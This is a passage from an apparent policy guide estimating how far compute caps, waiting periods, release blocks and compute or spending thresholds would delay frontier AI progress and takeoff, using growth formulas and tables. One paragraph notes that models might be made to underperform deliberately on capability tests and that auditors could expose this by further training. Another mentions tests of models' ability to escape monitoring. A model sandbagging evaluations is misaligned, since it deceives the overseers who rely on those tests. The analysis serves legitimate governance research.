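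A ban on capability research limits AI development the most, but even a total ban allows some progress. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could generate data before the ban to use afterwards, and that human staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply. No measure in the table reduces the number of human researchers, who can keep thinking about better algorithms regardless of how their chips are used.

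### Why blocking release may not slow research

While a regulator blocks the release of a finished model, the developer's staff can keep using it to build the next one, unless the block also covers internal use. Release seems like the natural time to intervene because that is often when the public learns of a new model.

During SB 27's waiting period, a developer may sell the new model to customers, evaluate it, train it further and use it for safety and security, but may not use it to automate capability research. The AI Futures Project expects such a rule to make new models public before they contribute to research inside the company, which would show society earlier what they can do. Blocking release instead lengthens the time a model is used inside the company before the public sees it, so outsiders know less about the systems that are building the next generation.

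A block might even speed up research for a while. A developer sets aside many chips to serve a popular new model, and if it can't sell the model, it may use some of those chips for experiments. This is less likely if customers want the older models a lot, because serving those takes chips too.

A release block causes delay mainly by reducing revenue. For example, if a company spends $50 billion a year on compute and expects a new model to bring in an extra $10 billion a year, a six-month block costs it $5 billion. If it cuts its compute spending by the whole amount, it has 10 per cent less compute for a year. Under the growth model described earlier, with λ at 0.5, a 10 per cent cut in research effort slows algorithmic progress by about 5 per cent, so the company loses about 19 days of progress over the year.

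Even that probably overstates the effect. Investors may cover the loss if they expect the regulator to approve the model. The company may also have paid for its chips long before the block, or be short of chips and electricity rather than cash. But the effect could be much larger if regulators hold back every new model, or might never approve one, because investors could then lose confidence. The block would also deprive the company of customer data and its rivals of outputs to copy.

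A review can also cover how the developer built the model. California's recommendations call for independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. A required test would directly limit research if the developer had to pass it before continuing a training run, but not if the developer only had to pass it before selling the model.

### Which models and companies a rule covers

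Even a strict rule has no effect on a company outside its scope. Legislators have mostly defined that scope by the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it, and frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

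Under either law, a developer that crosses the threshold must meet evaluation, reporting and protection requirements but can keep training.

Outsiders can estimate how many operations a model's training took with a common rule of thumb, which is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses at a time, multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. In a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models might use about 450 billion parameters at a time, with about 60 training tokens for each. Those figures imply about 27 trillion tokens and 7 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European line and below the Californian one.

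Anthropic provided better evidence in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. backslashN cites a later clarification that the count includes post-training, the reinforcement learning and other work that follows pretraining.

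Most of these models therefore fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, so the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model does not apply to them, although Anthropic may publish reports anyway. The company is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Nesov thinks its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, are probably above it, which is consistent with Kaplan saying only "most".

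### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed for a given capability, which leads directly to the problem with a fixed threshold: a model below the line can come to match one that used to be above it. The time this takes is:

months = 12 × log(compute of the original model ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

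Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and training efficiency improves sixfold a year. Log 3 divided by log 6 is 0.61 years, so after a little over seven months someone can train an equally capable model with 10^26 operations. If the original model took 10^27 operations, the wait is about 15 months. The table gives the wait in months for other rates of improvement, with the threshold at 10^26.

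| Compute of the original model | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year | Sixtyfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 12 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 10^27 | 25 | 15 | 6.7 |

The last column is based on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post about how quickly later models match an existing level of capability. A commenter objected that some models in its data were very inefficient, which made catching up look easier than it is, and expected a rate close to earlier estimates without them. For a leading developer's own models, the first two columns are probably the better guide. Some efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, so small developers may take longer than the table implies.

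Some improvements in training don't weaken a compute threshold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the engineering work needed to keep chips busy as clusters grow. That work makes training faster and cheaper, but a given model still takes the same number of operations, so it stays on the same side of the threshold.

Nesov's figures give a possible real case. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and methods found since are about three times as efficient, Anthropic could now reproduce its capabilities with 10^26. Nesov finds this somewhat reassuring because 10^26 is still a lot of compute. backslashN is more worried because many plans for an international agreement rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If dangerous models need less compute than the planners assumed, someone could train them on unmonitored clusters.

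A hard limit on training compute would slow AI progress more than a reporting threshold would, even as algorithms improved. Suppose developers would otherwise triple their training compute each year while efficiency rises sixfold. Effective compute then grows 18-fold a year without the limit and sixfold with it. Forecasters usually relate capability to the logarithm of compute, and on that scale the limit cuts growth to about 62 per cent of what it would otherwise be. Growth might slow further if researchers need ever larger runs to find better algorithms.

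### Moving the line

The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, then to catch equally capable models a regulator would have to cut a threshold of 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends regular expert reviews and notes that the European Commission can update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The experts would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given level of performance on a broad set of tests with less compute than before.

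As a threshold falls, it covers more companies, including some far from the frontier. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a 10^25 threshold would be about 100 times below the leading models and would burden smaller developers, which could help their larger rivals. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later weakens the comparison, since it puts many leading models less than ten times above such a threshold, or even below it. The concern about cost remains reasonable for safety rules that require a lot of staff time. For a compute cap or a waiting period, a second condition can exempt small companies.

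### Thresholds based on capability or spending

A capability threshold avoids the erosion because it is based on what a model can do, regardless of how little compute its training used. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. This fits Larsen and Dean's test a little awkwardly, since a developer could keep all its chips and researchers, though it would have to leave some of their potential unused.

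Choosing the number for a limit is difficult because the trend can change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A regulator relying on the old trend would have expected models to reach a limit set 0.1 below the latest model's loss in about four and a half years, but at the new rate they would reach it in less than eight months.

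Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Radar Digital reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own alignment problems. Anthropic would prefer to combine tests of finished models, tests of their ability to escape monitoring, and tests of how much AI contributes to building new systems.

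Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a Superhuman AI Researcher. They also show that a company could cheat with a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity, a form of the same measure, would be infinite even if the model were extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might struggle to judge an unusual training objective or a new way of dividing text into tokens. Researchers could also keep discovering better algorithms and save them until the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues still support the limit as a first standard that companies could improve.

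Tests of finished models can come too late, because a developer has to train a model before anyone can measure it, and by then the model may already be over the limit. Developers might also deliberately make models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should reveal the hidden ability. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that any set of tests can cover dangers nobody has thought of, so they use tests to adjust a compute threshold, not to replace it.

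A spending threshold applies to the developer as a whole, so it covers all of its research, including work on models too small to reach a compute threshold. SB 27 applies its cap and waiting period to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOPs. Once a developer has trained such a model, it can't escape these limits by making later models more efficient. It would have to cut its research spending below $1 billion, which would itself slow the developer down.

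New companies are harder to cover this way. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, $1 billion buys more capability each year, and a newcomer might never need a training run above 10^25 operations. A small company that copied a leader's algorithms could do dangerous work without spending nearly that much money. Companies can also move work to partners or argue about which salaries count as frontier research.

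## Estimate how long the delay would be

Once an evaluator knows which inputs a measure takes away, and from which companies, they can estimate how long the loss would delay AI development. For a cut in compute, anyone can make a rough estimate by hand. For waiting periods and postponed training runs, most published estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so it helps to know what goes into it.

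### Counting effective compute as it accumulates

The AI Futures Model, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE calculate effective compute by applying today's software efficiency to every operation a company has ever used for training. This causes little error while compute grows smoothly, but it makes the estimates poor when a rule suddenly takes away most of a company's compute.

Suppose a regulator cuts a company's compute tenfold. The company would keep its existing models, but it benefits from a better algorithm only by training with it, and it would have a tenth of the chips for that training. If a forecaster divides the accumulated stock of training by ten, the forecast overstates the slowdown, because it has capability falling tenfold overnight. If the forecaster instead keeps the stock and lets it grow more slowly, the forecast shows progress slowing by about half or less. This understates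 the slowdown, because it assumes that every new algorithm improves all the training the company did years ago.

The remedy is to value each operation at the efficiency of the day on which the company spends it. Let *E* be the effective compute in the company's best model, *T* the training operations it performs per year, and *S* its software efficiency. Then *E* grows by *T* × *S* a year, and the speed of progress is that growth as a share of what is already there:

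speed = *T* × *S* ÷ *E*

A tenfold cut in *T* makes progress ten times slower at first. But the company keeps its existing model, and its researchers keep improving the software. Because *E* now grows more slowly than *S*, the ratio climbs again until *E* and *S* grow at the same rate. From then on, if the number of chips stays fixed, AI advances only as fast as the software does.

### The slowdown from a cut in compute

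The speed of software progress depends on research effort and on how hard new ideas are to find. In the growth model described earlier, the growth rate of *S* is *R* ÷ *S*^*b*, where *R* is research effort, discounted for duplicated work, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Now compare two companies at the same level of capability. Both have a fixed number of chips, but one has *k* times less compute than the other, and its research effort is *r* times smaller. Let *N* be how many times slower the company with less compute advances.

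The smaller company is slower for two reasons. Its research effort is smaller by a factor *r*. It also has to reach the same capability with fewer chips, so its software must already be better, which makes the next improvement harder to find. By the growth law:

*N* = *r* × (*S* of the smaller company ÷ *S* of the larger)^*b*

The formula for speed shows how much better the software must be. Rearranged, it reads *S* = speed × *E* ÷ *T*. At the same *E*, the smaller company's speed is *N* times lower and its *T* is *k* times lower, so its software is *k* ÷ *N* times better. Substituting this gives *N* = *r* × (*k* ÷ *N*)^*b*, and solving for *N* gives:

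*N* = (*r* × *k*^*b*)^(1/(1+*b*))

If *b* is very large, further software improvement is almost impossible, so capability depends on chips alone and *N* equals *k*. A tenfold cut then makes progress ten times slower. If *b* is zero, ideas never get harder to find, so better software can fully replace the missing chips and *N* equals *r*.

In the second extreme, the formula leaves out a one-off delay, because it describes the speed of progress after it has settled and not the slower period just after the cut. If the cut doesn't affect research at all (*r* = 1), *b* is zero, and software efficiency rises tenfold a year, the formula gives *N* = 1, or no lasting slowdown. The company still ends up about a year behind, because it needs software ten times more efficient to do the same training on a tenth of the chips.

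For example, suppose a rule halves a company's compute, *b* = 1, and research effort is proportional to the square root of compute. Then *k* is 2 and *r* is 1.41. Their product is 2.83, and its square root is 1.68, so AI progress that would have taken 12 months takes about 20. Software research alone would slow by 29 per cent, but AI progress slows by 40 per cent because the company also has fewer chips for training.

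A tenfold cut with the same two values gives *N* = 5.6. A version of the AI Futures Model adapted to count effective compute in this way gives a similar median, about 6, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8. The timing of the cut makes little difference. With the other inputs at their medians, *N* stays between about 5.2 and 6 whatever the capability level, and is about 5 for a cut made two years before the Automated Coder.

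Two simplifications bias the estimate in opposite directions. The calculation treats AI development as one continuous training run, but companies sometimes start a model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips, so a real cut would probably delay them more than estimated. The calculation also assumes the company would cut training, experiments and AI labour by the same proportion. A real company would protect whichever of these matters most, which would make the delay shorter.

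### From a slowdown to a delay

If progress becomes *N* times slower, the delay is:

delay = (*N* − 1) × time the remaining work would have taken

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the very fast progress they expect once AI does the research) by about a year. They call this estimate rough, but readers can check it with the formula.

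In their example, capability research takes 66 per cent of compute before the cap, counting the customer conversations that the company trains on. Reducing that to 15 per cent is a 4.4-fold cut. A tenfold cut slows progress sixfold, and 6 is about 10^0.78. If smaller cuts follow the same power, *N* is 4.4^0.78, or about 3.2. The ends of the 80 per cent interval give 2.2 and 3.8. The table shows the resulting delay in months.

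| Time left without the cap | Low slowdown (2.2 times) | Median (3.2 times) | High slowdown (3.8 times) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 7 | 13 | 17 |
| 12 months | 15 | 26 | 34 |

An estimate of a one-year delay is therefore about right if the capability is six months away when the cap starts, which is roughly what the forecasters believe. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is May 2027, and the others' medians fall later that year. Someone who expects the same capability in 2030 should expect a much longer delay from the same cap, if the cap stays in force.

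The table carries over the assumption that compute stays frozen after the cut, but a cap set as a share of total compute lets compute grow with the total. Suppose training compute triples every year and software efficiency rises sixfold, so that effective compute grows 18-fold. If a cap makes software progress three times slower, efficiency rises only 1.8-fold a year, but training compute still triples. Effective compute then grows about 5.5-fold a year, which on the logarithmic scale that forecasters use makes progress 1.7 times slower rather than three times slower. Progress is slower than that in the first months after the cut, so the error is small if takeoff is near and large if it is years away.

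Gan's figure of about 0.11 months of delay for each percentage point of compute moved out of capability research provides a second check. At that rate, cutting the share from 66 to 15 per cent would cause a delay of a little under six months. The true figure in such a model would be higher, because each further point is a larger share of the compute that remains. This roughly agrees with the other estimate of a year, given how crude both calculations are.

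### The published estimates side by side

Lifland has used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of Anthropic's two voluntary measures and Amodei's proposed law. In the essay that announced them, Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence.

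| Measure | Capability that arrives later | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
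| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher | about 2 months | Lifland |
| The same | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 15 per cent compute cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | about a year | Larsen and Dean |

The two sets of figures for waiting periods agree well, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same group's modelling. The agreement suggests that the arithmetic is correct. If the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, both sets are wrong.

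Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals, as they stand, would not add the year or two he hoped for in September. On these numbers, they are right about the waiting period. But his plan also lets the government block training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and nobody can estimate how much delay that power would add without knowing how often the government would use it.

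### Why the numbers are so far apart

Six weeks is three times as long as 14 days, but the estimated delay is about ten times shorter. Lifland estimates that the postponement sets Anthropic back two to three days out of 42, or 5 to 7 per cent of the progress it would have made in that time, because the rest of its research continues. His figure covers only the postponed run. Anthropic is also moving researchers from capability work to safety, which would add to the delay.

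A waiting period repeats with every new model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) starts his criticism of the 14-day commitment by assuming that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, but the delay would be shorter because capability research continues during each wait. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Their estimate of 37 days is less than half of 84, and Lifland's estimate of four weeks is a third of it.

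A waiting period slows research most when models are improving quickly, and the difference can be large. Suppose that AI's contribution to the speed of research doubles every two years. A company restricted to models two months old then works at 94 per cent of the speed it would otherwise reach. If the contribution doubles every three months, as it might during takeoff, the same company works at 63 per cent. With the nine-month minimum age that the AI Futures Project suggested in August, the figures are 77 per cent and about 13 per cent. (The actual loss is a little smaller, because slower progress also narrows the gap between old and new models.)

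The delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI is longer partly for the same reason, since most of the extra waits before it fall in the period when being two months behind sets progress back the most.

A compute cap takes chips away from the day it starts, whether or not AI does any of the research. It slows progress by roughly the same factor before and during takeoff, so it adds the most time to the early stages, which would have taken longest. If the last stage of takeoff would take a month, a cap that makes progress three times slower adds only two months to it.

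elifland and romeo weigh the two kinds of rule against each other and find caps about as good or slightly better. They would prefer to have both, and would otherwise push for whichever is more feasible. They also discuss a "freeze", which sets a level of capability above which no model may do AI research at all. A waiting period allows AI labour to keep improving a few months late, while a freeze holds it at one level, so the freeze becomes more restrictive as the frontier advances. Evan Hubinger, whose argument prompted their post, favours blocking internal use of new models over moving compute away from research.

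Adding the delay from a cap to the delay from a waiting period overestimates the total. If a cap makes progress three times slower, a two-month-old model is only as far behind the newest one as a 20-day-old model would be without the cap, so the waiting period adds less delay. Lifland and colleagues hope that the cap and waiting period in SB 27 together might add "quite optimistically, a year or so", which is no more than Larsen and Dean expect from a strict cap alone. The bill doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the waiting period.

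### What a waiting period leaves open

Two waiting periods of the same length can produce quite different delays. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) lists the choices: how long the wait lasts; whether it blocks release, internal use or further training; and which version of the model starts the waiting period.

The last of these can decide whether there is any delay. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, while they train it. If a 60-day wait starts at the first checkpoint and training continues for another 60 days, the wait is over by the time the model is finished. annawang would prevent this by having the developer file a short fingerprint of each checkpoint's exact weights with an auditor. Nobody at the company could then use that checkpoint, except to test its safety, for a set number of days. The wait would be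 10 days at first and might rise to 90.

In annawang's version, training may continue during the wait. A rule that blocked training too would presumably cause a longer delay at first, but annawang rejects it because developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing and better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime. An auditor could release one named model early in an emergency, for example if the developer needed it to stop another model that was already doing damage.

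For his 60 to 90 day figures, Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. Anthropic's commitment covers only models that advance the frontier of capabilities. If a company improves its models in many small steps and counts only every third step as an advance, it can use the other two immediately.

The wait also has to be longer than the time a developer would take anyway. A company that already spends ten days testing a new model before its researchers may use it is delayed by only four days under a 14-day rule. None of the published estimates subtracts this time, so they will be too high for a cautious company.

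### Why Amodei thinks six weeks is a lot

Amodei compares the six-week delay with the gaps between competitors. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, he writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. He adds that no incident forced the delay. Anthropic had raised the alignment and security standard it wanted to meet before training the next generation, and it delayed the run from November to January mainly to improve both.

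This is a reasonable description of what Anthropic is risking commercially. If a new pretrained model arrives six weeks late, a rival may sell a better product for those six weeks. But we can infer little from it about when dangerous capabilities will arrive. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic is giving up only two or three days of progress towards those capabilities, and the same amount of its lead in them.

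The postponement may still have been worthwhile, since six weeks of security and alignment work may improve that model whether or not superintelligence arrives later.

Häggström's judgement of the 14-day wait is much harsher. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50. After the November essay he changed the 50 to 85. His figure was rhetorical, but the models give a similar one. A 37-day delay on an 18-month takeoff reduces average speed by about 6 per cent, from 90 to a little over 84. Whether such a small reduction is a useful first step or an evasion depends on whether the wait gets longer, which an estimate of the delay cannot show.

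### How other models disagree

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In its model, time horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve only through compute used for experiments. Because time horizons and compute have both been growing at constant rates, the paper derives that the two rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast.

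Suppose time horizons double every four months. Going from tasks of one working day to one working month is a 20-fold increase, or about 4.3 doublings, which takes 17 months. If compute growth halves, each doubling takes eight months and the same increase takes 35 months. The delay is about a year and a half.

This result concerns slower growth in compute, which might follow from a fall in investment or a shortage of chips. A cap instead lowers the level of compute once, after which growth continues. The paper's logic also applies to that case. If compute normally triples every year, a 4.4-fold cut sets it back by about 16 months, and capabilities should eventually run about 16 months late. Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year is close to this, although they start from the opposite view of how research works.

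This disagreement matters more for a total freeze on compute. If algorithms improve only through experiment compute, progress slows towards a halt once compute stops growing. In the AI Futures Model, better AI systems also make research more productive, so progress continues on a fixed number of chips. The paper acknowledges that its assumption about experiment compute is contestable and rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without more hardware. Its model is therefore unsuitable for anyone who thinks such a takeoff is likely and wants to estimate what a freeze would do during one.

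Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) provides evidence in the other direction. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute it took to develop each one. Even a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

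Caps could still slow AI progress despite that finding. Barnett asks whether researchers could have developed a given idea within a limit, but a cap on a whole company also reduces how many ideas its staff can test at once. The company would also have fewer chips on which to use its discoveries. For this reason, in the slowdown formula, a tenfold cut would still make AI progress about 3.2 times slower if research effort didn't fall at all (*r* = 1) and *b* were 1.

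### The assumptions that move the answer

Most of the spread in estimates of *N* comes from *b* and from *a*, which sets how strongly research effort depends on experiment compute (*r* = *k*^*a*). The table shows how many times slower progress would be after a tenfold cut.

| | *b* = 0.3 (ideas stay easy to find) | *b* = 1 | *b* = 3 (ideas get much harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.3 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
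| *a* = 0.5 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| *a* = 0.7 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 8.4 |

To estimate *a*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters polled AI researchers about how much their progress depends on compute. These researchers know the work best, but few have ever had their compute cut tenfold, so most had to imagine the effect.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, a tenfold cut in compute makes software progress 2.8 times slower. But AI agents need compute too, so if AI did all the labour and the number of agents fell tenfold along with everything else, software progress would be ten times slower, and so would AI progress as a whole, whatever the value of *b*. The more of the research AI does, the more delay a cap adds by covering the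 agents as well as the experiments.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the previous year and that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration. Tadepalli's main argument is that this share is too high, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for their experiments, and the extra compute also speeds up the work. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share below 50 per cent. If he is right, limits on research compute would slow companies more than METR's figure suggests.

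It is harder to estimate *b* by asking people, so forecasters infer it from history. When software progress runs at a steady rate, the growth law implies that *b* equals the logarithmic growth rate of research effort divided by that of software efficiency. Suppose research effort triples every year. If efficiency also triples, *b* is 1. If efficiency rises tenfold, *b* is about 0.48, and with *a* at 0.5, the slowdown caused by a tenfold cut falls from a factor of 5.6 to 4.6. In the adapted AI Futures Model, most of the uncertainty in *N* comes from uncertainty about the current rate of software progress.

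Fast software progress also shortens the time left before takeoff ends, which reduces the delay further. With the same 4.4-fold cut, if software efficiency triples every year and a capability is 12 months away, the formula gives a 3-fold slowdown and a delay of about 24 months. If efficiency rises tenfold every year and the capability is only 6 months away, the slowdown is 2.7-fold and the delay is about 10 months. The people with the strongest reason to want a cap, those who think AI is moving very fast, should therefore expect it to gain them the least time.

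### Reporting the result

An estimate of delay is of little use unless it specifies the capability being delayed, the measure's start date, and what developers would do without the measure. "A 60-day wait delays AI by four months" leaves out all three. A better version would be: "If every American developer waited 60 days before using each improved model for research, starting in January 2027, superintelligence would arrive roughly three to five months later than in the AI Futures Project's forecast." Rounding also matters, because a figure such as 126 days would imply accuracy to within a day, when the main inputs are a poll and a disputed growth rate.

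Anyone estimating the delay should get the range by varying the assumptions, and should state which one changes the result most. For the 15 per cent cap, uncertainty about the slowdown factor gives a delay of 7 to 17 months if the capability is six months away. Changing the time left from 3 to 12 months raises the median delay from 7 to 26 months. A planner would therefore learn more from a better forecast of when takeoff will happen than from a better value of *b*. These results should be reported separately from the 16 months derived from the time-horizon model, because the two approaches differ on whether AI can speed up its own development at all, and an average would hide that difference.

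These figures are also gross of some losses. They leave out any overhang and whatever rivals outside the rule do in the meantime.

The range should include the chance that the measure comes too late. Kokotajlo's median implies an even chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher exists by May 2027. On that view, a cap that took effect in June 2027 would have at least an even chance of adding no time before that milestone. If the cap would add a year when it started early enough, the expected delay would be at most six months, and a planner who needed the full year would have to start the cap sooner.

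## Subtract catching up, workarounds and rival developers

A cap that delays a capability by 13 months on paper delays it by less in practice if developers catch up after the cap ends, find workarounds while it lasts, or have rivals it doesn't cover. An evaluator can roughly estimate how much delay is lost to each.

### Catching up after a restriction ends

People use the word "overhang" for several different things. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, it means how much more capable leading developers could quickly make their systems if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by scaling up training compute. The unit is orders of magnitude of compute, so a developer that is allowed to train with 10^26 operations but has the chips for 10^27 has an overhang of one order of magnitude.

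An overhang does no harm while the restriction holds. It causes a burst of progress only if the restriction ends suddenly (or developers suddenly find a way round it) and progress can then return most of the way to its old path.

Suppose a one-year pause begins six months before the Automated Coder would have arrived, and takeoff would have lasted 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example. After the pause, developers might continue at their old speed, or they might move at double speed until they have regained half or all of the lost year. The table counts months from the start of the pause.

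| | Automated Coder | TED-AI | Length of takeoff | Net delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 | 24 | 18 | 0 |
| Old speed afterwards | 18 | 36 | 18 | 12 |
| Half of the lost year regained | 15 | 30 | 15 | 6 |
| All of it regained | 15 | 24 | 9 | 0 |

In the last row, takeoff starts nine months late but still ends on the original date, so safety researchers get nine more months with weaker models and nine fewer with the strongest ones. That is a bad trade if the useful work happens during takeoff.

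AI Impacts expects developers to recover some but not all of the progress lost to a pause, though it does not know how much. If developers in 2018 could have made only a far worse model than GPT-4 with the same compute, then chips alone cannot restore lost progress. Developers also learn from each training run how to do a larger one, and better models bring in the revenue, investment and staff needed for the next generation. A pause interrupts all of this, so full catch-up is unlikely.

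However, chips keep arriving during a pause. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A developer whose total stock grows at the same rate would end a year's pause with 2.5 times as many chips, an overhang of about 0.4.

A limit on compute might also push researchers towards more efficient methods, which would work even better on larger clusters. AI Impacts doubts this, since developers already have strong reasons to look for better algorithms. But researchers who expect their compute to double soon may neglect ideas they would pursue on a fixed budget, so some of this effect seems possible.

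How much a developer can catch up after a pause also determines how much of its lead it loses. A developer that pauses alone for three months loses three months of its lead if it resumes at its old speed. If it catches up completely, it keeps its lead, but the pause has delayed nothing. So when a company says a pause would barely reduce its lead, the pause would probably add little time for safety research.

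### Ending a limit suddenly or slowly

Suppose developers would triple the compute in their largest training runs every year, and a government freezes the size of those runs for one year. If the freeze then lapses, developers who have the chips can triple their runs at once. If the ceiling instead rises ninefold a year, they take another year to catch up to where they would have been without the freeze. If it rises threefold a year, they stay a year behind for as long as the ceiling exists.

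A rising ceiling leaves the unused chips in place, so it prevents a jump only while it lasts. According to AI Impacts, a ceiling might end early if a government lets it expire, repeals it after a frightening foreign advance, or loses a case in court. It helps to decide in advance what will replace the ceiling.

The problem gets worse the longer a restriction lasts. The AI Futures Project expects international agreements to last longer than domestic rules, so more "dry tinder" would build up, meaning compute that developers could turn to capability research if the agreement collapsed. Takeoff might then be very fast. A cap on the share of compute used for research has the same weakness, because developers can move chips from serving customers back to research when the cap ends.

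Other measures allow much less catching up when they end. When a 60-day waiting period ends, developers can immediately use models up to 60 days newer than before. AI Impacts also notes that the overhang argument does not apply to policies that make compute more expensive or slow the spread of ideas.

### Working around the rule

A company gains little by using its research chips to build up training data before a pause, because those chips cannot train models at the same time. It gains more by using chips that would otherwise serve customers, because it can use all its chips to serve customers during the pause.

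Outsourcing can be harder to spot. The AI Futures Project describes how an outside firm could buy access to a developer's model, use it to generate and grade training data, and send the results back. The developer would appear only to have served a customer. If a company under the 15 per cent cap disguises another 5 per cent of its compute this way, its real cut in capability research is 3.3-fold rather than 4.4-fold. By the same rough method, the delay to a capability six months away falls from about 13 months to about nine. The proposed ban on buying AI-generated data would close this route if somebody could enforce it.

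A company might also move abroad to avoid delay. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on its servers. These figures are for building delays, but they suggest that companies would also pay heavily to avoid a long research cap.

A frontier developer that moved abroad would struggle to find enough chips, at least at first. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving about 18 per cent for everyone else. The developer would have to compete for that share while the US government controlled exports of new chips. AI Impacts is unsure whether American developers could escape domestic rules by moving, but warns that very strict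 rules could make them try. When a law applies based on where the work takes place, a state law is easier to escape than a federal one.

### Training spread over many sites

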